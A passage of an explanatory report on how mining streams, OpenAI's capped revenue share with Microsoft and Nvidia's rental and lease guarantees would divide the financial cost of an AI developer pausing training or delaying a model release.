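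Franco-Nevada couldn't charge First Quantum for undelivered gold, because the formula tied the gold owed to copper shipments and the mine shipped no copper. The terms announced in 2012 include a top-up if an expansion of the mill runs late, but no payment for a general stoppage. Franco-Nevada warns investors that it may not be entitled to any material compensation when a mine shuts down, temporarily or permanently. The pledged shares didn't help much either, because they were in a company whose mine had just lost its contract. A lender that had taken a dangerous model as collateral would have the same problem.

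First Quantum still had to pay its own bills. Looking after the idle mine, with 1,300 workers on site, cost about $15 million a month in 2025. The company also still had net debt (debt minus cash) of $4,751 million at the end of September 2025, according to FMDRC Zambia's *First Quantum posts stronger copper output in Q3 2025*. That figure covers the whole company, which could still earn money from its mines in Zambia.

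Almost two years into the stoppage, First Quantum raised money by selling another stream. Royal Gold, another financier of mines, paid $1 billion upfront for gold from First Quantum's Kansanshi mine in Zambia. Bloomberg's *First Quantum Shares Surge on $1 Billion Royal Gold Deal* (2025) reported that the deal eased the balance-sheet pressure caused by the closure. First Quantum (2025) also extended its debt through a series of bond transactions. The company therefore managed its fixed debts partly by taking on an obligation that shrinks when output falls. In exchange, it gave up a good deal of future gold, which Royal Gold expects to average 35,000 to 45,000 ounces a year over the next decade.

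The Cobre Panamá stream shifted only a small part of the loss to Franco-Nevada. The share can be estimated roughly from the mine's sales in the third quarter of 2026, when First Quantum was processing old ore. Infobae's *Cobre Panamá vendió 13.463 toneladas de cobre* (2026), which draws on First Quantum's quarterly report, gives sales of 13,463 tonnes of copper, 5,818 ounces of gold and 121,712 ounces of silver. The copper brought in $191 million. At Franco-Nevada's assumed prices for gold and silver, total sales were worth about $226 million. Under the stream's delivery formula, Franco-Nevada would gain about $21 million on its ounces, or 9% of that total.

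In the earlier notation, ρ is therefore about 0.09, compared with 0.3 in the hypothetical example. If those sales had stopped, the mine's owners would have borne about 91% of the missing revenue. A stream that covers only a by-product slightly reduces the operator's losses from a stoppage, but First Quantum's other costs were far larger than this saving.

### The claims against Panama

Both companies sought compensation from Panama. First Quantum began one arbitration at the International Chamber of Commerce and another under the free trade agreement between Canada and Panama, and Franco-Nevada brought its own case. In March 2025 First Quantum agreed to drop the International Chamber of Commerce arbitration and suspend the other. Franco-Nevada suspended its case that June.

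Franco-Nevada has received some metal since then. In May 2025 the government allowed First Quantum to export 122,520 tonnes of copper concentrate stored since the closure. Franco-Nevada received the equivalent of 11,208 ounces of gold that year, and its revenue from the mine recovered to $38.3 million. In April 2026 the government approved the processing of about 38 million tonnes of ore that First Quantum had mined before the stoppage.

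This second programme has earned First Quantum very little. According to Infobae, it made a gross profit of $13 million on sales of $203 million in the third quarter of 2026. Franco-Nevada doesn't share the processing costs, so it gains from each delivery even when First Quantum makes almost no profit.

Mining itself hasn't restarted. On 30 September 2026 a commission of ministers recommended negotiating a new agreement, according to Franco-Nevada's *Cobre Panamá Update* (2026). President José Raúl Mulino announced formal talks in November, and First Quantum welcomed the announcement in its own *Cobre Panamá Update* (2026). The government and First Quantum first met on 23 November. The government expects to give an update by the first quarter of 2027, according to finanzen.at's *Panama, First Quantum begin talks on giant copper mine’s reopening* (2026).

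Mulino insists that any settlement must end the international arbitrations against Panama. If that includes Franco-Nevada's case, the company might start receiving gold again but lose its claim for the deliveries it missed during the shutdown. Franco-Nevada depends on the outcome of the talks but is not part of them, since they are between the government and First Quantum.

### Ore that waits and models that age

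The mine still had about 2.7 billion tonnes of ore in its reserves at the end of 2025. The contract measures deliveries in ounces, not years, so the schedule will resume where it stopped if the mine reopens. Franco-Nevada has also been lucky with the gold price, which averaged $1,943 an ounce in 2023 and $3,435 in 2025, while the price it pays under the first stream hardly moved. An ounce the mine failed to deliver in 2023 is now worth much more to Franco-Nevada than it was then.

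An AI developer's output doesn't wait like this. Suppose a stoppage lasts six months, and compare what it does to three assets.

- Gold in the ground arrives six months late. If its price stays the same and investors want 8% a year, it loses about 4% of its value.
- A cluster of chips with a useful life of five years loses 10% of that life, because newer chips keep appearing while it sits idle.
- A finished model loses sales as rivals improve. If its potential sales fall by 5% every month whether or not the developer has released it, a six-month delay removes about 26% of everything it would ever have earned.

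The rates are invented, but their order seems right for frontier models. A stoppage mostly postpones the financier's income from a mining stream, but it would destroy some of the income from a stream on a model. Counting deliveries in units of use wouldn't solve this, because by the time the financier received its full quantity, fewer people would want the model. The financier could also ask for access to the developer's later models, but then a training pause would cost it money too.

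A financier that understood this would charge more or ask for protection. Mining finance already has clauses that provide it. Franco-Nevada describes minimum royalties, which require fixed payments even when a mine isn't producing. Its 2024 stream on Cascabel, a project in Ecuador, adjusts if the development timeline changes, and the owner backs it with corporate guarantees. Clauses like these would move the cost of a pause back to the developer. With a high enough minimum payment, a stream would work much like a lease.

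Ore also deteriorates in storage, and it can release acid into the surrounding water, which is one reason Panama let First Quantum process the stored ore. The plant recovered only 67% of the copper in that ore in the second quarter of 2026, compared with an expected average of 90% over the mine's life, although the ore's low grade may explain part of the gap. The ministers' commission also wants any new agreement to lead to an orderly closure with no extension, so some of the ore still in the ground may never be mined.

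Cobre Panamá shows who lost money after the shutdown, but it is weaker evidence about decisions to stop. A court stopped the mine, so First Quantum never had to weigh a stream against its loans when deciding whether to carry on. The case therefore can't show whether an operator financed by a stream would stop more readily than one financed by debt.

The court's order also meant that both companies could blame Panama, and Franco-Nevada could hope for compensation from it. If a developer withdrew its own model, the financier could blame only the developer, and might argue that it had broken a duty to keep producing. However, Franco-Nevada's warning to investors covers operators that choose to suspend work, which suggests that a voluntary stoppage could also leave a stream holder unpaid, though the exact wording of the contract would matter more in that case.

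Franco-Nevada could also afford the loss. It had 120 producing assets in March 2026, and its total revenue rose 64% in 2025, to $1,822.8 million, helped by the gold price. There are far fewer frontier AI developers than mines, so a financier would find it harder to spread its risk among them. An industry-wide slowdown would stop all its streams at once.

No AI developer is known to have sold a stream on its model's output, although a private contract could exist.

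## OpenAI's revenue share with Microsoft

OpenAI pays Microsoft a percentage of its sales, which is the closest thing to a mining royalty at a leading AI developer. Microsoft is much more involved than a mining royalty company such as Franco-Nevada, because it also rents computing capacity to OpenAI, resells OpenAI's models and owns about a quarter of the company.

### How the terms changed

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, with $1 billion. It has since provided billions of dollars' worth of computing through its cloud service, Azure, according to *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* (Edwards, 2025). Microsoft promised $13 billion in total, which news reports usually give as the amount it has invested. It had paid $11.6 billion by the end of September 2025, according to a filing quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5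 billion loss last quarter*. The figure in its annual report for the year to June 2026 was $11.9 billion, according to CentrumXP's *Microsoft po raz pierwszy wyjawił, ile zarobił na współpracy z OpenAI*.

The original agreement entitled Microsoft to 20% of OpenAI's revenue through 2030, according to The Information, a technology news site. Microsoft paid OpenAI a share of what it earned by reselling OpenAI's products. Planning documents from early 2023, which came out in court, set a target return of $92 billion on Microsoft's investment, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

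The partnership also included an unusual "AGI clause", under which Microsoft would have lost its exclusive rights once OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), as *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* explains. AGI loosely means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and researchers don't agree on a test for it.

In October 2025 the companies announced that the revenue share would last until an independent panel of experts verified a declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would receive the payments over a longer period, but OpenAI (2025) gave no schedule. On an earnings call the next day, Microsoft described the limit slightly differently, as "until AGI or through 2030".

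The AGI condition lasted six months. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but under a total cap. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models. In exchange, it no longer pays OpenAI a share of the revenue from reselling them, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026).

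Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft has publicly confirmed the 20% revenue share, as Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) points out. The $38 billion figure for the cap comes from one unnamed person who spoke to The Information. Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026) and Business Today's *OpenAI-Microsoft cap AI revenue-sharing payouts at $38 billion* (2026) repeat the figure but rely on the same source.

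| Term | What the companies state | What news outlets report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Percentage | Unchanged in April 2026, no figure | 20% |
| Cap | A total cap, no figure | $38 billion |
| Last year of payments | 2030 | 2030 |
| Sales that count | Include revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other clouds | Include ChatGPT subscriptions |
| OpenAI's saving | No figure | $97 billion, if it meets its revenue goals |

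Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue includes sales through other cloud providers, according to a joint statement that Microsoft published in February 2026, when Amazon agreed to invest in OpenAI. OpenAI therefore can't avoid paying this share by selling through Amazon instead of Azure.

### What the AGI clause rewarded

Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI stood to gain at Microsoft's expense by persuading the panel that it had reached AGI. With sales of $50 billion a year and a 20% share, OpenAI would have owed Microsoft $10 billion a year. If the share would otherwise have run to the end of 2030, verification at the start of 2029 would have saved OpenAI about $20 billion. Verification would also have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights.

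Microsoft also had some reasons to welcome a declaration of AGI. Until OpenAI made one, the October terms limited how much computing power Microsoft could use to try to build AGI from OpenAI's technology. Microsoft's licence also covered models made after AGI, and its shares in OpenAI might have risen in value. But it would have given up a lot of revenue.

PPC Land's *Microsoft and OpenAI restructure partnership with new governance framework* notes that, with the panel, the decision no longer depended on either company's commercial judgment. This made an unjustified declaration less useful to OpenAI. But OpenAI still chose when to make the declaration, and it had a financial reason to aim its research at whatever the panel would accept. The companies' announcements mention a contractual definition of AGI but don't include it.

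The clause could also have made a training pause more expensive. If OpenAI expected verification in 2029 but paused training for a year, it might have owed another year of royalties, or $10 billion in the example. A developer near the threshold would have had an extra reason to keep training just when many people would want it to be careful.

The October terms could also have made safety warnings less believable. A developer that holds back a model because it is dangerously capable is also claiming great technical progress. That claim could have helped OpenAI end its payments to Microsoft, so outsiders had a reason to doubt it. Microsoft had a reason to play down the model's abilities.

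The April amendment removed these incentives from the royalty. OpenAI still benefits from impressing investors and customers with its progress, but no longer gets a discount from Microsoft for doing so. Nothing in the published terms indicates that the clause ever changed what either company said.

### When OpenAI would reach the cap

At a 20% share, OpenAI reaches the $38 billion cap on its payments to Microsoft after $190 billion of shared revenue. The Information reported that OpenAI could have owed as much as $135 billion through 2030 under the old terms, which implies a revenue goal of $675 billion. The reported saving of $97 billion is the difference between $135 billion and the cap. OpenAI saves that much only if it meets the revenue goal, and it saves nothing if its shared revenue never exceeds $190 billion.

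The announcement leaves unclear whether the "total cap" covers every payment since the partnership began or only those after April 2026. The subtraction above suggests that The Information counted the $135 billion and the $38 billion over the same period, but it doesn't show when that period began.

Counting earlier payments toward the cap probably wouldn't much change the date OpenAI reaches it. Microsoft received a net $865.8 million from the revenue share in the first nine months of 2025, according to leaked documents described in appgefahren's *Microsoft*. Gross payments may have been higher, since Microsoft was also paying OpenAI at the time. Even if $5 billion of earlier payments count, OpenAI would reach the cap only about six months sooner at its recent level of sales.

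OpenAI's revenue was about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*, so its royalty for that quarter should be about $2 billion. Its annualised revenue was $50 billion by the end of November, which implies a royalty of about $2.5 billion for the fourth quarter. If royalties count toward the cap only from the date of the amendment, these two quarters plus an estimate for May and June would use up roughly $6 billion of it by the end of 2026, leaving about $32 billion.

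What happens next depends on sales from 2027 to 2030:

- If they average $100 billion a year, OpenAI reaches the cap in the summer of 2028.
- If they stay at $50 billion, it reaches the cap in early 2030, and the cap saves it about $8 billion.
- If they average less than $40 billion, it never reaches the cap.

These dates are rough because they assume that all of OpenAI's revenue counts and they rely on annualised revenue, which is a projection. OpenAI calculates it by combining active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's report.

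Still, I wouldn't take it for granted that OpenAI will reach the cap early.

 Its sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September 2026, then stayed flat for two months, partly because customers were less impressed by GPT-6.2.

### What a six-month delay costs Microsoft

OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its sales of products such as ChatGPT subscriptions, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Delaying a model's release therefore reduces these payments only by Microsoft's share of the sales the model would have added.

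Suppose OpenAI has a new model ready at the start of 2027 that would add $20 billion a year to its sales. OpenAI then finds a safety problem and holds the model back for six months, losing $10 billion of sales. Microsoft's 20% share of those sales would have been $2 billion. Whether Microsoft loses that money for good depends on the cap.

OpenAI's existing models bring in $50 billion a year in the first two versions below. In the third, competition has cut this to $15 billion. In the versions with a cap, $32 billion of the cap remains.

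| | No cap | Cap reached anyway | Cap not reached by the end of 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft receives in 2027–2030, release on time | $56 billion | $32 billion | $28 billion |
| Microsoft receives in 2027–2030, release delayed | $54 billion | $32 billion | $26 billion |
| Microsoft's loss | $2 billion | About $0.3 billion, from waiting | $2 billion |
| OpenAI's loss, before any savings in running costs | $8 billion | About $9.7 billion | $8 billion |

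In the middle column, OpenAI would have reached the cap in April 2029, and the delay pushes that back by about seven weeks. Microsoft misses $2 billion in early 2027 and collects it roughly two years later, which costs it about $0.3 billion at 8% a year.

So if OpenAI is sure to reach the cap, the royalty gives Microsoft almost no reason to care about the delay, and OpenAI bears almost the whole loss. In the pause formula, ρ is nominally 0.2, but its effective value is about 0.03 because OpenAI pays most of the missing royalty later. The royalty still eases OpenAI's cash needs during the delay, since OpenAI pays $2 billion less in those six months.

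Once OpenAI has paid the full $38 billion, it keeps all of its revenue, so each dollar of lost sales costs it a full dollar instead of 80 cents. But it also gets the full benefit of any testing that prevents a withdrawal.

A longer stoppage could permanently reduce the total Microsoft receives, not just delay payment. If OpenAI's sales stayed flat at $50 billion a year, it would owe Microsoft $40 billion from 2027 to 2030 without a cap, but only $32 billion remains under the cap. A six-month halt to all sales would reduce the uncapped royalty by $5 billion, and Microsoft would still receive the full $32 billion by the end of 2030. A one-year halt would reduce the royalty by $10 billion, to $30 billion, and Microsoft would permanently lose $2 billion.

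### Microsoft's shares and OpenAI's Azure bill

The royalty is a small part of what Microsoft has at stake. Microsoft's share of OpenAI fell from about 27% in October 2025 to 24% in September 2026, according to Infobae. In December OpenAI was trying to raise money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which would make that stake worth about $300 billion. Reuters' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target* reported that OpenAI had earlier aimed for about $1.4 trillion. The lower valuation reduces the value of a 24% stake by about $36 billion, almost as much as the royalty can ever pay.

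A delay that lowered OpenAI's value by 0.7% would therefore cost Microsoft as much as the $2 billion of lost royalties in the example. But a delay could protect the value of Microsoft's stake in OpenAI if investors thought that a dangerous release might bring lawsuits or new restrictions, so the stake does not always give Microsoft a reason to want a faster release.

Azure is different because OpenAI has committed to buying it, contracting in October 2025 for an additional $250 billion of services. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that OpenAI's commitments made up 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $281 billion.

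Microsoft earned $10 billion from OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, about as much as OpenAI's entire revenue for that quarter. Microsoft doesn't publish how much of this was royalty. If the royalty was about $2 billion, the other $8 billion came mostly from Azure. At that pace, OpenAI would take almost eight years to buy the $250 billion of services in its contract, so its bills may have to rise, depending on the contract's schedule.

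Over a six-month delay, OpenAI would buy $16 billion of Azure services at the third-quarter pace, while its royalty would fall by only $2 billion. The published terms include no right to suspend Azure purchases during a safety stoppage, and it isn't clear from them whether OpenAI must spend a minimum each year. If it only has to spend the total by a distant date, it could buy less during a pause and catch up later. With annual minimums, the commitment would work like the fixed lease in the earlier example.

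OpenAI could afford a delay of this size. It told the Wall Street Journal that it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of the third quarter. But it has large operating losses and about $750 billion of computing commitments through the end of the decade, so it will probably need more money from investors.

Microsoft would also suffer if OpenAI ran short of cash. OpenAI owed it $7.2 billion for past transactions at the end of September, up from $6 billion three months earlier. Microsoft might therefore prefer a short delay to a release that could bankrupt OpenAI, but it would have reason to worry about a long delay.

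### Whether Microsoft has a say over releases

The published terms give Microsoft no right to force or veto a model release. The April 2026 amendment does affect where OpenAI launches its products, which "ship first on Azure" unless Microsoft can't and chooses not to support them.

The earlier terms of OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft apparently restricted the release of open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model and run it on their own computers, so the developer can't withdraw it later. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it was "now able to release open weight models that meet requisite capability criteria", which suggests that it wasn't free to do so before. The restriction was probably meant to protect Microsoft's exclusive rights, but it shows that a financing partner's contract can limit what a developer releases.

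Microsoft may also have access to models that OpenAI hasn't released. The October terms gave it rights to OpenAI's research, including models meant only for internal use, until 2030 or the verification of AGI, whichever came first. The April announcement keeps Microsoft's licence to models and products through 2032 but doesn't mention research. Neither announcement addresses whether Microsoft could sell a model that OpenAI was holding back. If it could, a delay by OpenAI alone wouldn't keep the model off the market.

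Microsoft has been willing to pressure OpenAI over where OpenAI sells its models. According to CRN's *Microsoft, OpenAI Alter Partnership Terms, Revenue Share*, the Financial Times reported in March 2026 that Microsoft was considering suing OpenAI and Amazon on the grounds that their deal breached its exclusive rights. Microsoft didn't sue, and the April amendment allowed OpenAI to sell through any cloud. That dispute was about distribution, so it is weak evidence of how Microsoft would react to a safety delay.

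The full contract isn't public, and Microsoft is a large enough shareholder and supplier to apply pressure in private. The amended agreement was in force when OpenAI paused training and canceled a release in 2026, so it didn't prevent either decision.

OpenAI has its own reasons to avoid delays. In December 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, told staff that "time-discounted revenue" would become the company's guiding measure, according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*. By that measure, a dollar earned next year is worth less than a dollar earned now, so a delay counts as a loss even if every customer waits. Brockman also told them to resist commercial pressures that "get in the way of the mission", but he didn't say how much revenue OpenAI should give up for a safer release.

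## Nvidia's revenue share and guarantee for AI clouds

Nvidia, the largest supplier of AI chips, announced a programme at the start of July 2026 that guarantees a minimum income to AI clouds that rent out its chips. In exchange, Nvidia collects a share of the clouds' revenue, not developers' revenue. The guarantee means Nvidia bears part of the loss when the clouds' customers stop renting.

### How the programme works

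An AI cloud buys Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia agrees to rent the capacity back at preset prices, typically for six years. If the cloud finds a customer who will pay more, it can stop supplying Nvidia and rent to that customer. Nvidia then takes a share of the revenue if the deal meets criteria that its quarterly filing doesn't list (Nvidia, 2026). Nvidia's rental commitments under these contracts came to $36 billion on 26 July.

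The programme is for clouds that can't borrow enough to buy chips. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the contract backing a loan is usually a five-year take-or-pay deal with a hyperscaler, which must pay whether or not it uses the computing capacity. AI startups want shorter contracts, and companies that run finished models for others won't commit for more than a year. Clouds that serve these customers lack the long contracts lenders usually rely on, so Nvidia's guarantee gives lenders assurance instead. The guarantee also brings Nvidia more buyers besides the hyperscalers, which are developing their own chips.

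The first partners are Sharon AI, an Australian cloud that plans to install up to 40,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and Firmus, which is building a site in Indonesia for up to 170,000. Sharon AI's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was only $1.9 million, according to Quartr's *SharonAI (SHAZ) Q2 2026 earnings summary*. Nvidia's promise is worth $4.88 billion, or about $813 million a year, so a lender to Sharon AI's project is relying on Nvidia's credit.

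Neither Nvidia nor the clouds want to use the guarantee, but Sharon AI includes it in a "total contract value" of about $8.8 billion. IT Brief Australia reports this figure as the company's estimate of committed customer spending, though Sharon AI hopes to earn more than half of it from someone other than Nvidia.

Firmus expects $25 billion to $30 billion over six years, but sources differ on whether that money is committed. The Next Web's *Nvidia offers AI startups compute now, payment later* (2026) describes it as committed offtake, while Nishball and colleagues call it expected customer revenue, a much weaker claim.

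AMD, Nvidia's main rival in this market, has offered clouds a similar deal since 2025. AMD agrees to rent back part of the capacity for its own software development if the cloud can't sell it all.

### What the cloud and Nvidia receive

Nishball and colleagues illustrate the terms with a cloud that rents out GB300s for $6.75 an hour in the first year. Nvidia has promised to rent them itself at a floor price of $3.68. Nvidia takes 40% of the $3.07 above the floor, or $1.23, and the cloud keeps the remaining $5.52 of the rent.

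Suppose the market rent is only $2.50 an hour. The cloud rents the chip to Nvidia for $3.68 instead, and Nvidia loses $1.18 an hour if it rents the chip out again at the market price.

| Market rent per chip-hour | Cloud receives | Nvidia gains or loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $6.75 | $5.52 | Gains $1.23 |
| $3.68 | $3.68 | 0 |
| $2.50 | $3.68 | Loses $1.18 |

In general, if p is the market rent, b the floor and s Nvidia's share, the cloud receives b + (1 − s)(p − b) when p is above b, and b when it isn't. Nvidia could lose more than the table shows. If it can't find a customer and has no use for the chips itself, it loses the whole $3.68.

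The floor falls over time. In this illustration it averages $2.36 over six years, so it must average about $2.10 over the last five. At a market rent of $2.50, the cloud would therefore draw on Nvidia's guarantee in the first year, but not in a typical later year. Sharon AI's floor has a similar average, about $2.33, but Nishball and colleagues expect most clouds to negotiate more than the illustration assumes.

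The 40% share is also an assumption. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia offers to take a cut of AI cloud revenue* reports that neither Nvidia nor its partners have disclosed the real percentage. The same article, citing Bloomberg, describes a different arrangement in which developers receive credits to spend on AI in return for a share of their future sales. That would be much closer to OpenAI's royalty, but Nvidia's announcement and filing mention only a share of the clouds' revenue.

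Nishball and colleagues estimate that a cloud would earn an annual return of 25.4% on short rentals with the guarantee, compared with 40.7% without it. If the cloud had to rent everything to Nvidia at the floor price, its return would be about zero or slightly negative.

The guarantee therefore looks expensive, but many of these clouds couldn't borrow the money for a cluster without it, so the 40.7% return isn't available to them. All three returns come from a model and depend on how quickly rents fall from $6.75. SemiAnalysis also sells rental price data, financial models and due diligence to lenders, so it gains if more lenders enter this market.

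### How lenders decide how much to lend

A lender to one of these clouds starts with the bad case, in which Nvidia rents everything at the floor. It divides the cash the project would then generate by the interest and principal due in the same period. Banks want this figure, the debt service coverage ratio, to be at least 1.3, especially in the first few years. Nishball and colleagues report that this typically leads to loans of 70% to 80% of the assets' value.

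Suppose a cluster costs $1 billion and would generate $200 million a year at the floor, after running costs. If that income must be at least 1.3 times the debt payments, the payments can be at most $154 million a year. At 7% interest over six years, they would repay a loan of about $733 million, or 73% of the cost. The lender receives every payment on time. The owners put in the other $267 million and receive $46 million a year, or $277 million over the six years, which is barely more than they invested.

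In this example, the project's cash could fall by 23% before it missed a debt payment. The lender needs that margin because Nvidia's guarantee doesn't cover every risk. According to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’*, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts in November that the company's credit support takes effect only if a partner can build and deliver the computing infrastructure. If the cloud finishes late or its chips keep failing, the lender may have no claim on Nvidia.

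CoreWeave's borrowing gives an idea of how much a strong guarantor can lower interest rates. It paid 5.9% on part of an $8.5 billion loan backed by a contract with Meta, compared with about 10% on its unsecured bonds. Meta's bonds yielded about 5%, so lenders charged roughly 0.9 percentage points more for the risk that CoreWeave would fail to deliver. Nishball and colleagues expect the first loans with Nvidia's guarantee to have interest rates between 5.9% and 10%.

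CoreWeave has also borrowed against shorter contracts without such a guarantor. In August 2026 it arranged a $2.6 billion loan for about five years, backed by customer contracts that average around three. The parent company guaranteed the whole loan, according to Makhana Mornings' *Who carries the risk when AI chips are financed?* (2026), and the interest rate is 5.5 percentage points above the benchmark. The margin is typically about 2.25 points on loans backed by a hyperscaler. If the customers leave after three years, CoreWeave's shareholders bear the loss that Nvidia would share under its programme.

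### When a developer stops renting

Short contracts make it cheaper for a developer to stop. In the SemiAnalysis illustration, a one-year rental at $6.75 an hour costs about $59,000 per chip, while a six-year contract at a fixed price would cost about $4.00 an hour, or $35,000 per chip each year. The one-year renter in effect pays an extra $24,000 per chip for the right to leave after that year. A developer that stops then owes nothing more under the one-year rental, but still owes $175,000 per chip under the six-year contract.

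If the cloud can't find another customer after the first developer leaves, Nvidia pays for the chip under its guarantee. At first-year prices, the cloud then receives $3.68 an hour instead of $5.52, a loss of $1.84. Nvidia pays that $3.68 and loses its $1.23 revenue share, so it loses $4.91 an hour if the chip sits idle. The two losses add up to the $6.75 that the developer has stopped paying, and Nvidia bears 73% of the total. Under an ordinary six-year take-or-pay contract, the developer would have borne the loss.

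The cloud could probably have found another customer in 2026. Demand for short rentals was so strong that some clouds asked customers to prepay up to 100% of the contract's value. A developer that has prepaid for a year saves nothing by stopping after three months, unless it can get a refund. Nvidia hasn't published how quickly a cloud can return to the floor after a customer leaves.

The programme does little for the developers whose pauses would matter most. Nvidia names Baseten, Fireworks AI and Together AI as typical customers, and these companies mainly help others run and adapt models. Large AI developers can commit for three years or more, according to Nishball and colleagues, and usually get lower prices by doing so. Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio is more important for OpenAI.

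### The guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus

In July 2026 Nvidia was reportedly discussing a guarantee of about $250 billion for a data centre campus in Pike County, Ohio, that OpenAI plans to use. *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) also mentions $350 billion of possible chip financing. The companies signed a smaller deal on 17 August. Under its terms, SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, will build and own the campus and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years (Nvidia, 2026). Nvidia guarantees up to $105 billion and is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy.

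Fortune (2026) linked the reduction to investors' worries about artificial demand for chips, but most of the cut seems to come from the guarantee covering less of the campus. OpenAI plans to use 8 gigawatts of computing capacity there, and the guarantee covers the first 4.25. If the $250 billion was for the whole campus, this change alone would reduce it to about $133 billion. Nvidia may also choose to support another 3.8 gigawatts, which would add about $94 billion at the smaller guarantee's rate per gigawatt.

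Nvidia pays only if OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent. SB Energy must first try to find a new tenant at the same price and, if that fails, try to sell, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings*. This is another residual-value guarantee, so Nvidia covers only the shortfall below a set minimum. OpenAI has agreed to repay any payout, though it might not be able to after a default.

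The title of that article separates the rent too sharply from the buildings. Nvidia describes its guarantees as covering defined portions of the lease and power payments. The buildings' value determines how much of this sum SB Energy can recover elsewhere, so Nvidia's risk depends on both OpenAI's solvency and the market for data centres.

The guarantee for each of the nine buildings starts when the building is ready and its lease begins. Nvidia expects the first guarantee to start in its 2029 financial year, which begins in early 2028. According to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías* (2026), Nvidia's exposure will grow as SB Energy finishes more buildings and shrink as OpenAI pays rent. The guarantees last up to 20 years but end early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating or terminates a lease under its terms.

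None of this makes it cheaper for OpenAI to pause. A pause wouldn't trigger the guarantee, and OpenAI would still owe rent on any finished buildings, though it would owe no rent in Ohio during a pause before the first building opens. The guarantee may make future pauses more expensive, because it helps OpenAI take on a 20-year commitment that lenders wouldn't have accepted on its credit alone.

If a long stoppage led to a default, Nvidia would have a lot of control over the site. Its options include taking over the lease, making SB Energy look for another tenant and starting a sale (Avcioglu, 2026, *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee*). Nvidia could also put off the decision for up to a year by covering the project's costs, according to The Next Web. The delay might give OpenAI time to recover, but Nvidia could instead help a rival move in and keep training. The campus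 must use Nvidia's chips, with limited exceptions, whoever the tenant is.

### The $500 billion plan

A week before the Ohio deal, Nvidia announced a plan with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors. According to Fortune (2026), the money would go into SPV leases like those described earlier. The financial firms would arrange the debt and place much of it with insurers and retirement funds.

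As with other SPV leases, the AI company would still owe rent during a pause. Nvidia may protect the investors against part of any fall in the equipment's value. According to Axios' *Nvidia's plan for Wall Street could add fresh fuel — and risk* (2026), Nvidia may support the residual value of "up to 25% of an opportunity", deciding project by project. That is presumably at most $250 million for a $1 billion cluster. If Nvidia guaranteed the maximum on $500 billion of projects, it could lose up to $125 billion, slightly more than the Ohio guarantee.

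So far, the parties have signed only memorandums of understanding for the $500 billion plan. Nvidia warned in its August filing that these "may not lead to definitive agreements". Two months later, Makhana Mornings still described the plan as subject to final agreements.

Nvidia has since become more cautious, at least in public. Jensen Huang, the chief executive who led many of these deals, left in November 2026. A few days later Kress promised that Nvidia would be "disciplined and selective" in its support. She said future financing would prioritize land, power and buildings, which keep their value longer than chips.

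### Whether Nvidia is financing its own demand

Critics call these arrangements circular because Nvidia supports companies that then buy its chips. For example, it put $30 billion into OpenAI's $110 billion funding round, and its equity investments totaled $99 billion by July 2026. If the customers couldn't otherwise afford the chips, Nvidia's sales would overstate how much people are willing to pay for AI. Some investors seem to share this worry. The price of insuring against an Nvidia default reached a record in July, according to The Next Web.

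Huang, then chief executive, denied that the Ohio deal was circular, saying that OpenAI would pay the lease. The State of AI accepts this but considers it irrelevant, because OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating and SB Energy therefore needs Nvidia's credit to borrow the money for construction.

Huang's answer on the $500 billion plan was stronger. The State of AI reports that the financial firms will judge the customer, the demand and the resale value for themselves, and that at least 75% of each project will not have Nvidia's support. Investors with that much of their own money at risk have good reason to check whether the demand is real.

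Nvidia's profit margins help explain why it might accept risks that an independent lender would refuse. It makes about $75 of gross profit on every $100 of sales. If a guarantee leads to a $100 sale that wouldn't otherwise have happened, Nvidia can pay out almost $75 before it loses money on the deal. This argument is much weaker when chips are scarce, since Nvidia could then sell them to someone else without a guarantee.

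The best evidence would be whether customers keep renting the chips without Nvidia's help. By November 2026 Nvidia had made no payments under its guarantees, according to ABC Color, and its commitments to rent from AI clouds had fallen from $36 billion to $32 billion. Both facts are encouraging but weak evidence so far, because the commitments shrink whether outside customers use the capacity or Nvidia uses it for its own research, and the Ohio guarantees, which make up most of the total, haven't started.

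### What an industry-wide slowdown would cost Nvidia

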